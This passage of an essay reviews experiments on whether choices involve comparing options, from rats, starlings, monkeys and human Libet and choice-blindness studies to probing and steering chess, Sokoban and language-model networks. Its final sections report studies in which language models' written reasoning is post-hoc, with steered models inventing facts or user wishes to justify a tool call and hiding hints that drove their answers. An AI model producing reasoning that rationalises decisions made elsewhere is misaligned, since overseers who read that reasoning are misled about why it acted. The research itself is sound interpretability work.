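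Another possible reason is that three of the five tasks let people choose between two responses. De Wit and colleagues cite research in which rats that had such a choice in training stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. One explanation is that a rat with a single lever ends up pressing it constantly, so it no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press and loses track of what pressing achieves. If that is right, the two requirements are connected in practice, because having an alternative helps keep an animal's behaviour under the control of its evaluation.

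Everyday habits are easier to find. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn people ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. The party guest might likewise leave the peanuts alone if the same bowl were on his desk at work.

Researchers have since reported more success in creating habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour. The researchers excluded around half of the participants in one version of that task and 30% in another, and they have not yet tested whether it measures the same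 thing as other habit tasks.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that some apparent habits may be goal-directed actions. A participant who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still enjoy a few more has good reason to keep pressing for them. The experimenter has not devalued the crisps enough, and will mistake her pressing for a habit.

Even with thorough devaluation, the test can't show why somebody kept pressing. She may have pressed out of habit, without evaluating the crisps at all, or she may have concluded that she didn't want them and pressed anyway, in which case her deliberation was idle.

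### Starlings with one key or two

Devaluation can show that an animal evaluates an outcome, but not that it weighs one option against another. Alex Kacelnik's group at Oxford has approached that problem by timing starlings. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) distinguish two ways a bird might choose between two sources of food. It might take time to compare their values, or it might process each separately and go for whichever it is ready to peck first. The group's *Sequential Choice Model* is based on separate processing. Wild birds usually come across one piece of food at a time, so they need to respond efficiently to single items much more often than they need a special procedure for choosing.

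If a bird has to compare two options, choosing between them should take longer than accepting one on its own. If each option instead prompts a response independently, and the bird acts on whichever response is ready first, choosing should be faster.

To see why, suppose a starling takes either 2 or 6 seconds to peck a red key when only that key is lit, and either 4 or 8 seconds to peck a green key, with equal probability in each case. Its average is 4 seconds for red and 6 for green. Now suppose that both keys light up and the bird pecks whichever it is ready to peck first. There are four equally likely combinations:

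| Time for red | Time for green | What the bird does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Pecks red after 2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 8 seconds | Pecks red after 2 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds | Pecks green after 4 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 8 seconds | Pecks red after 6 seconds |

The bird chooses red three times out of four, after 3.3 seconds on average instead of 4. It chooses green only once, after 4 seconds instead of 6. Both averages fall because slow responses tend to lose the race and so go unrecorded. The fall is larger for green, which wins only when the bird is unusually quick to respond to it.

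Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, found this pattern in real starlings. They trained 12 wild-caught birds to recognise six symbols and included nine of the birds in the analysis. Each symbol stood for a number of food pellets and a delay, such as four pellets after 10 seconds or one pellet after 5 seconds. In tests, the birds sometimes saw one symbol and sometimes chose between two. The faster they responded to a symbol on its own, the more often they chose it from a pair. On average they responded as fast or faster when they had a choice than when they saw one symbol, and the difference was greatest for the symbols they liked least.

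These results make a slow comparison at the moment of choice unlikely, but not a fast one. If the race saved half a second and a comparison took a tenth of a second, choices would still be quicker than single responses. The evidence for the overall speed difference is also fairly modest, with nine birds and a *p*-value of 0.027.

The birds' earlier experience with other options did affect how they valued each one. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review of the group's work, describes a study in which starlings responded to a food source more slowly if the other sources nearby were richer. Such a bird may not compare two keys when they light up, but how readily it pecks each one already reflects the other options it has had.

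Whether a race counts as a comparison is partly a matter of definition. The result of a race depends on both runners' speeds, even if nobody measures them against each other. Unlike the modified Robot 3, a race also passes the test of changing one score and leaving the other alone, because a bird that became quicker to peck green would choose green more often even if its response to red stayed the same. It therefore seems reasonable to count a race as a comparison of options, provided that each option's speed depends on an evaluation of what would follow from choosing it.

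Monteiro and colleagues didn't show that this condition holds. Occasional trials without food revealed that the birds had learned how long each delay lasted, so they knew something about what would follow. But the experimenters didn't devalue the food. After weeks of training, the birds might have pecked at a symbol quickly out of habit, like Adams's well-trained rats. Monteiro and colleagues also caution that a race may describe only fast human choices, not those people reason about.

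### Silencing part of a monkey's brain

Like Robot 4's log, brain activity could reflect a choice without helping to produce it. Neuroscientists have had to consider this possibility in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, a region towards the back of the brain. When a monkey has to look left or right depending on which way some dots are moving, the activity of LIP neurons builds up as evidence for one direction accumulates. Many researchers took this activity to be the decision in progress.

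Katz and colleagues tested this in 2016 by injecting LIP with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The injections had no effect on the monkeys' choices, and another team found only a small bias. This looked like evidence that the most studied decision signal in the brain recorded decisions without causing them.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a larger part of LIP on one side of the brain and tracked the effects over time. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking left or right. In the first 100 trials after the first injection, every monkey chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were right on about 60% of early trials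 when the correct answer was on that side, and on 80 to 100% when it was on the other.

The bias then faded, and in most sessions had almost gone after 500 trials. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol. (The fourth received a different treatment, in varying doses.) Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent, so the drug had not worn off. At the end, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, so they had recovered only in the task they had been practising.

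An effect that fades is easy to miss when it is averaged over a whole session. A bias that starts at 30 percentage points and shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500 averages 15 points over those trials but only 5 over a session of 1,500. Jeurissen and colleagues think the earlier teams also silenced too few of the relevant neurons (about two-thirds of the volume silenced in their own study), which would have let the remaining neurons compensate faster.

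The robot with a backup controller raises the same problem, but the monkeys' backup took a few hundred trials to become effective, so the experimenters could observe the effect of silencing LIP before that effect disappeared. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know where the backup is. It could be in the rest of LIP, on the other side of the brain or in another area that carries similar signals.

Silencing an area is a much cruder intervention than setting a verdict. It shows that the area contributes to choices, but not what it contributes. The monkeys might have evaluated the evidence correctly but neglected one side of space. In the dots task, at least, they had no trouble seeing the evidence, because the experimenters showed the dots on the unaffected side. Their eye movements were also normal. In an older experiment that came closer to setting the verdict, electrically stimulating neurons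 that represented one target made monkeys choose that target slightly more often.

LIP's role may also be narrow. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, found that silencing LIP mainly affected choices that monkeys made with their eyes. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a deeper structure, made LIP activity rise higher than usual before the monkey chose. This suggests that the threshold for ending a decision lies outside LIP.

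So it may be a mistake to look for one place in the brain that holds the decision. In the experiments by Jeurissen and colleagues, the evidence on the screen continued to influence the monkeys' choices throughout, but the neurons that passed on that influence changed. A monkey can meet the requirement that a decision control behaviour even if no single brain area is indispensable.

### Libet and the decision to move

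In the most famous experiment on whether decisions control behaviour, published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to use a clock to report when they became aware of the intention to do so. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported time of the intention. Many readers concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the conscious decision comes too late to control the movement. Libet thought that people could still consciously veto the movement.

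Even on that reading, the experiment wouldn't show that people fail the control requirement, because that requirement doesn't say the evaluation must be conscious. The experiment also reveals little about evaluation of any kind. The participants had no reason to prefer one moment for flexing a wrist over another, so they were only picking, as people do from a bowl of identical sweets. *The performance of mind* adds that they had consciously decided to make the movement well before the readiness potential began, when they agreed to follow the instructions, and had left only the exact timing open.

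In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues challenged the idea that the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before. The average is bound to rise, because activity has to climb to reach the threshold. When activity climbs partway and falls back, no movement follows, so that stretch isn't included in the average.

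The same thing would happen with a share price. Suppose we found every occasion on which a share first reached £100 and averaged its price over the preceding month. The average would rise towards £100 even if the price had moved at random, so the start of the rise would not mark a decision that the price should reach £100. Similarly, in Schurger's model the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, rather than when the average starts to rise. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts the crossing at roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of the decision.

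Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect. Other explanations of the readiness potential have problems too, and *Probing for intentions* concludes that its early part doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. If Schurger is right, the fluctuations would help settle when Libet's participants moved, just as some arbitrary process must settle the matter for anyone who picks without a reason to prefer one option. That would not threaten control when people do have reasons.

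### A choice about $1,000

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared choices made with and without reasons in the same people. Participants first rated 50 charities and causes. They then saw two at a time and pressed a left or right key. In "deliberate" trials, they chose which of the two they would like to give $1,000. In "arbitrary" trials, both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed. The screen and the movements were the same in both conditions, but the choice affected the charities only in deliberate trials.

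The 18 participants in the analysis took 2.33 seconds on average in deliberate trials and 0.99 in arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance. When the two ratings were close, participants took longer over deliberate choices (2.52 seconds instead of 2.13) but not over arbitrary ones.

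A clear readiness potential came before arbitrary choices, but it was absent or at least much weaker before deliberate ones. In individual tests, 14 of the 18 participants showed the expected trend in arbitrary trials, but only five did in deliberate trials. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same in both conditions. So the readiness potential can't simply be a sign that the brain is getting ready to move, and Libet's result may not apply to choices that people care about.

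The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent is weaker than the evidence for a difference. One of the main analyses was inconclusive, and another favoured absence by only about three to one. Maoz and colleagues didn't ask when people became aware of their decisions, partly because watching a clock can change the readiness potential. They point out that their study doesn't show that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate decisions.

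The behaviour is better evidence about the control requirement than the brain signal is. By changing what the key presses would achieve, the experimenters changed whether people's values influenced which key they pressed. Fifty causes make 1,225 possible pairs, so the participants can't just have memorised their answers and must have worked out most of them when they saw the pair. But the experimenters didn't change the ratings, so the agreement between ratings and choices is only a correlation.

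The participants took longer over hard choices than easy ones, but this could have happened without their comparing the charities. Maoz and colleagues reproduced the response times with a race much like the one in the starling model, in which support for each charity builds up separately until support for one reaches a threshold. Support for the preferred charity builds up faster when the choice is easy (at a rate of 0.23, in the model's units) than when it is hard (0.18), so hard choices take longer even though nothing in the model measures one charity against the other. The participants may well have compared the charities in a richer sense, for example by thinking about how many lives each could save, but their response times can't show whether they did.

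### Reasons for a choice that someone else made

A 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues showed why we should be careful with people's answers when we ask whether they compared their options. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

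Johansson's group named this *choice blindness*. Researchers have since found it with sounds, tastes, smells and textures, and in moral and political opinions. Poor memory doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, as the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the original researchers found people's explanations for switched faces no less certain, specific or emotional than those for real choices.

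People often take choice blindness to show that reasons are made up after the fact. For the switched faces, this is clearly true of any reason that fits only the rejected face, because it can't have produced the choice. But the experimenter switched the faces after the participant had chosen, so the experiment can't show how she chose. She might have compared the two faces carefully, picked one based on that comparison, and then failed to notice that she was holding the other. Her explanations for the faces she had actually chosen might also have been accurate, but we couldn't tell by listening to her, because her false explanations sounded just like the others.

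*Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people's pupils and behaviour show signs of detecting a switch even when they don't mention it. The participants' silence therefore doesn't show that they had no lasting preference. Some may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong but found it easier to answer the experimenter's question than to accuse him of cheating.

The switch can also change what people want afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that when people believe they chose an option they had actually rejected, they come to like it more. This may be partly because they have just explained what is good about it. If so, a reason that played no part in one choice could still help determine the next.

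## Experiments on whether trained networks compare options

People can be wrong about how they made a choice, and experimenters can observe only a little of what happened in their brains. Neural networks are easier to inspect because researchers can read and change any number inside them. Training rewards a network for good actions regardless of how it chooses them, so a network that plays chess well may have learned a large set of direct responses to patterns on the board, or it may have learned to compare moves. Researchers can't tell which from its moves alone.

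### Probes and steering

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activity*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from this activity. Suppose a network drives the delivery robot, and two numbers in the network's activity at the fork are usually about (3, 1) before the robot takes Route A and (1, 3) before it takes Route B. A probe could subtract the second number from the first and predict Route A if the result is positive.

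The probe might work even if the two numbers, like the letter in Robot 4's log, had no effect on the wheels. *Activation steering* tests for an effect by adding a chosen direction to the activity. If we add (−2, 2) to (3, 1), we get (1, 3), the pattern that normally comes before B. If the robot now takes B, the numbers affect its route. In *activation patching*, a similar method, researchers copy in activity from a run on a different input.

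A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe that reads only the raw input, or one that reads an untrained network. Even if a probe passes this check and steering changes the route, the numbers it reads may represent only that the network is about to take A. To get evidence that the network compares options, we would still have to find the scores behind the choice and change one of them, as with Robot 3.

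### Chess with and without search

In some chess programs the comparison is easy to find because programmers wrote it in. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards promising moves. Its *value* output predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search visits moves that lead to better positions more often, and the engine plays the most visited move. Like Robot 3, it evaluates several options by what would follow from each, and the result determines what it does.

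In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained networks to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

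The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, although its rating against other programs was 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

This system compares options, and the comparison controls its moves, but a short program around the network does the comparing. The network itself scores one move at a time. The system can fail to finish a game that it has almost won. The network sorts chances of winning into 128 bands, and in a winning position several moves may fall into the top band. In one game, a smaller version had to pick between moves with equal scores, and it chose a line that took five moves to reach checkmate when it could have forced checkmate in three. Because the system has no memory of its earlier moves,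 it may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move directly. In tests with a small network, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that scores every move. The scoring version had about 30 times as many training examples, but it was still 252 rating points stronger when both had the same number. (A player with that advantage should score about 81% against the other.)

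The direct version learned only which move Stockfish rated best, and nothing about how good the others were, so its weaker play doesn't show that comparing moves makes a network play better. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap in playing strength would disappear if the direct version learned from Stockfish's ratings of all the moves.

Their tests of Leela are more informative on this point, because Leela's policy does learn from the whole distribution of visits in a search.

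| How the program chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy output alone | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela's value output for the position after each legal move | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |

Leela plays better when it scores the position after each move than when it outputs a move directly. This suggests that explicit comparison helps, but scoring every position also took about 27 times as long, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference. Leela's lower rating when it outputs a move directly doesn't rule out an internal comparison, so researchers had to examine the network's internals to check for one.

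### Looking ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network without search. The network is unusually easy to interpret because it keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were more likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on a square where a pawn must take it, then checkmates with a rook.

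If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, the square where the rook will land should matter before White has moved the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching in activity from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect in the middle layers, cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. Patching most other squares had much less effect. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

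They also blocked the flow of information about what the piece could do after that future move, such as which squares a rook could attack from where it landed. In 60% of puzzles, this would have cut a 50% chance of playing the right move to 18% or less. So the network seems to use information about what would follow from a move, at least in difficult positions that it gets right. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle, and note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

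In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of around one half. When Cruz disrupted the network's activity on the square where one of these moves would land, the other move became more likely. Disrupting activity on the square of a later move in the sequence following one first move often also made the other first move more likely.

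The rise in the other move's probability is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. If two moves have equal weight, each has a probability of 50%. Halving the second move's weight raises the first move's probability to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%, even though the first move's weight hasn't changed. More importantly, a disruption two moves later in one line could affect the choice between the two first moves. This suggests that the network represents both options and that the strength of each depends partly on what would come later. Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results.

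*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a newer Leela network evaluates moves largely separately. The researchers broke the network's activity down into thousands of *features*, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two moves the network rated highest. On average, only 7% of the combined set influenced both moves. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move and 8.4% when it rated the two similarly.

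Lin and colleagues also changed the apparent consequences of a move. In one position, White's queen could take a pawn and give checkmate. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind another move at 35.8%. One of Black's knights blocked a black rook's path to the pawn. The researchers took the activity that marks a square as defended by the rook and copied it to the pawn's square. The probability of taking the pawn fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could capture the queen there.

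This resembles outcome devaluation in rats and comes closer than the other experiments to changing one option's score inside a trained network, but it was a single worked example. Overall, the network's choice resembles the race that may explain how starlings choose. The consequences a move would have seem to affect how strongly the network favours it, so this race probably counts as a comparison in at least some positions.

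### When the right move disappears

Sandmann and colleagues found positions where Leela's policy network seems to work out the right move and then doesn't play it. They applied the network's final step to the activity after each layer, to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not after the last one. They call these *forgotten puzzles*, and some of the forgotten moves would have led to checkmate in two.

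To study the cause, they selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that met the same conditions as Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, except that the network got them wrong. Look-ahead still seemed to work normally. The square of the later move mattered as before, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the right move usually gave up a piece, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move, which neither captured a piece nor gave check.

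Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. So caution seems to be a major cause of the forgetting, but it is sometimes useful.

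Whether these puzzles show a failure of control depends on what we count as the network's verdict. If look-ahead produces the verdict, the late layers override it and control fails, as it does when a player works out that a sacrifice wins but is too nervous to play it. But the late layers may be part of the evaluation too. The network's rating was 1670 when Sandmann and colleagues stopped it one layer early and 2268 when they let it finish, so the last layer usually improves its play a great deal. A move that leads partway through may then be only provisional, and a forgotten puzzle would show poor evaluation rather than poor control.

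The network's value output partly supports the first reading. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy preferred, but only when the researchers gave it the two resulting positions. That doesn't happen when the policy runs by itself. With enough search, Leela examines such positions and then recovers the forgotten moves.

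### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Earlier work had shown that the network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it might have learned to plan.

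Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

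The researchers could also watch these routes develop. Pieces of a route grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When they made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

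To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate first step to the start of the long route. They counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a check, they repeated the test with directions from random probes.

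| Layer the researchers steered | Player walked the long way | Same test, random directions | Player pushed the box the long way | Same test, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network's plan controlled its behaviour, because the network followed the altered plan even though it was worse than the original. After steering, the probes also showed a new route for the rest of the way, so the steering had changed the plan and not just the next step.

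The evidence for comparison is weaker. Bush and colleagues claim that the network evaluates its plans, but they base this on examples of plans that changed, and a network could change a plan without comparing it with another. It might keep the first route that works, like the modified Robot 3. The network's usual preference for the short route doesn't show that it compares routes either. If routes grow one square at a time from both ends, the shortest will tend to join up first, even if nothing compares it with a longer one.

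Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how a Sokoban network can replace a blocked plan. They found that the network stores future moves in particular parts of its activity. The connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position, and they extend a plan one step at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the plan and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over. The network therefore rejects a route because of where it would lead, which is a simple evaluation by consequences. It also has an alternative available, but this mechanism tests whether a route is possible and doesn't have to rank two routes that both work.

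### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so a model writing a rhyming couplet could wait until the end of the second line to choose the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation. A model that plans chooses the rhyme earlier and then picks words that lead up to it. The paper's example begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to the paper, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a variant of this prompt, planned ahead for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

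If the model represents both words before it writes the line, it has alternatives, unlike a network that represents only one rhyme. But both words could be active only because they rhyme with "grab it". We would need to know whether the model also evaluates the lines they would lead to, for example whether it favours "rabbit" because a line about a rabbit would explain the carrot.

Researchers have since looked for planning in many other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning across 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The paper divides planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, and in *backward planning*, it chooses words in the second line that help it reach that rhyme.

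*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the first stage clearly, in the Qwen-3 family of models. Steering the activity that represents a rhyme made the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, end the line with a different rhyme. To test the second stage, the researchers kept the words that a steered model had written before the new rhyme and let the model finish the line without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully, but the new words evidently did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

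*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows more clearly that a probe can find information a model barely uses. Ma and Rui tested three model families, including Qwen3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the break between two rhyming lines, and it did better in larger models. But patching the activity at the line break affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where five components carried about 90% of the effect. The other models kept relying on the word at the end of the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no influence.

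This may be consistent with the steering results for Qwen-3, because steering can show that a model will respond to a rhyme in its activity without showing that the model normally relies on that information at the line break. All three 2026 studies used openly available models. Two of them found stronger signs of planning in larger models, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

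Even if a rhyme represented in advance controls how the line ends, the model may not have compared it with other words. The rhyme may be only an early conclusion, or a response to the sound of the first line. Researchers could look for a comparison between "rabbit" and "habit" by changing the carrot in the first line to a cigarette, which makes "habit" a better ending without changing how well either word rhymes. If the model switched to "habit", the cause might still be just the association between cigarettes and habits. As with the two roads, researchers would have to find the model's evaluation of each ending and change only one.

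## Experiments on whether a language model's written reasoning controls what it does

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This *chain of thought* often reads as if the model is making a decision by weighing several options and choosing one. If the text controls what the model does next, we can follow the decision by reading it. But the text may instead have no effect on what the model does, like Robot 4's log.

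Deliberation that doesn't affect behaviour is easier to detect in a language model than in the party guest with the peanuts, because researchers can intervene on the model and run it again on the same question. They can delete or rewrite its reasoning, or change the network's activity before it writes anything.

As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models acted on biased hints their written reasoning never mentioned. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answers often stayed the same.

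### Four hypotheses

Suppose a user asks a model to book a restaurant table. The model can use a booking tool, which is a separate program, or ask the user for more information. It writes six sentences about the request and then uses the tool. Those sentences could be related to the act in at least four ways:

- **The text controls the act.** Nothing settles the matter until the model has written its reasoning.
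- **An earlier internal verdict controls both.** The network's activity settles the matter before the first word, and the text only makes a case for it.
- **The text checks or revises an early leaning.** The model starts out inclined to use the tool, but a reason that comes up in the text can still change the outcome.
- **The model needs the text on hard tasks only.** On easy ones it would do the same without it.

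Two experiments would distinguish these hypotheses. One changes the text but not the early activity, and the other changes the early activity but not the text.

| Hypothesis | If we rewrite only the text | If we change only the early activity |
|---|---|---|
| The text controls the act | The act follows the new text | The act stays the same |
| An earlier verdict controls both | The act stays the same | The act changes |
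| The text checks or revises a leaning | The act changes if the new text gives a strong enough reason | The act changes unless the text speaks clearly against it |
| The model needs the text on hard tasks only | The act changes on hard tasks | The act changes on easy tasks |

The second experiment is hard to do. When researchers change the early activity, they usually let the model write new reasoning too, so they can't tell whether the act changed because of the text or in spite of it.

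### Tool choices before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model's choice to use a tool comes before its reasoning. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, lists of tools and requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. Sometimes none of the tools was suitable, as when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume.

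The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity just before the reasoning began, whether the model would use a tool. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model used a tool than to one where it didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. The best probes had AUCs above 0.9 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

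The probes did worse a short way into the reasoning and became almost perfect by the end. The early predictions matched the final ones more than 80% of the time, so the text could have changed some decisions. Some of the agreement would also arise by chance. About 57% of When2Call requests need a tool, and two unrelated sets of predictions with "tool" as the answer 57% of the time would agree on 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of requests.

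To test whether the early activity affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the model's average activity in cases where it went on to use a tool and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. They then steered the model by adding multiples of this difference to its activity, or subtracting them, while it read the request and wrote its response. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed what the model did, in tests of 100 requests each.

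| Model and test set | Steered away from using a tool | Steered towards using a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's own summary gives the range as 7 to 79%.) As a control, the researchers steered the model with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed none of the choices, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

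The reasoning usually supported the new choice. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote without steering that it couldn't play "Baby Shark", but with steering it wrote that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed. Their classifications agreed in 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these they classified the new reasoning as inventing facts or wishes to support the choice. This resembles choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they never made.

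An earlier verdict seems to control both the text and the act, but the text may also pass on part of the steering's effect. When Qwen3-4B responded without writing any reasoning, the strongest steering changed only 18% of its When2Call choices in one direction and 29% in the other, compared with 49% and 62% when it wrote reasoning. If the text had no influence, leaving it out shouldn't weaken the steering. In one case, steering away from tools led the model to write almost three times as much about a request for a hair salon in Pleasanton. It wrote about whether it also needed the name of the state, and ended by asking the user for more details. However, the steering may have been weaker without reasoning simply because the model wrote fewer tokens and so received less steering.

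### Answers before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did a similar experiment with yes-or-no questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. They applied probes to the models' activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

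They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version that another model had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
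| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

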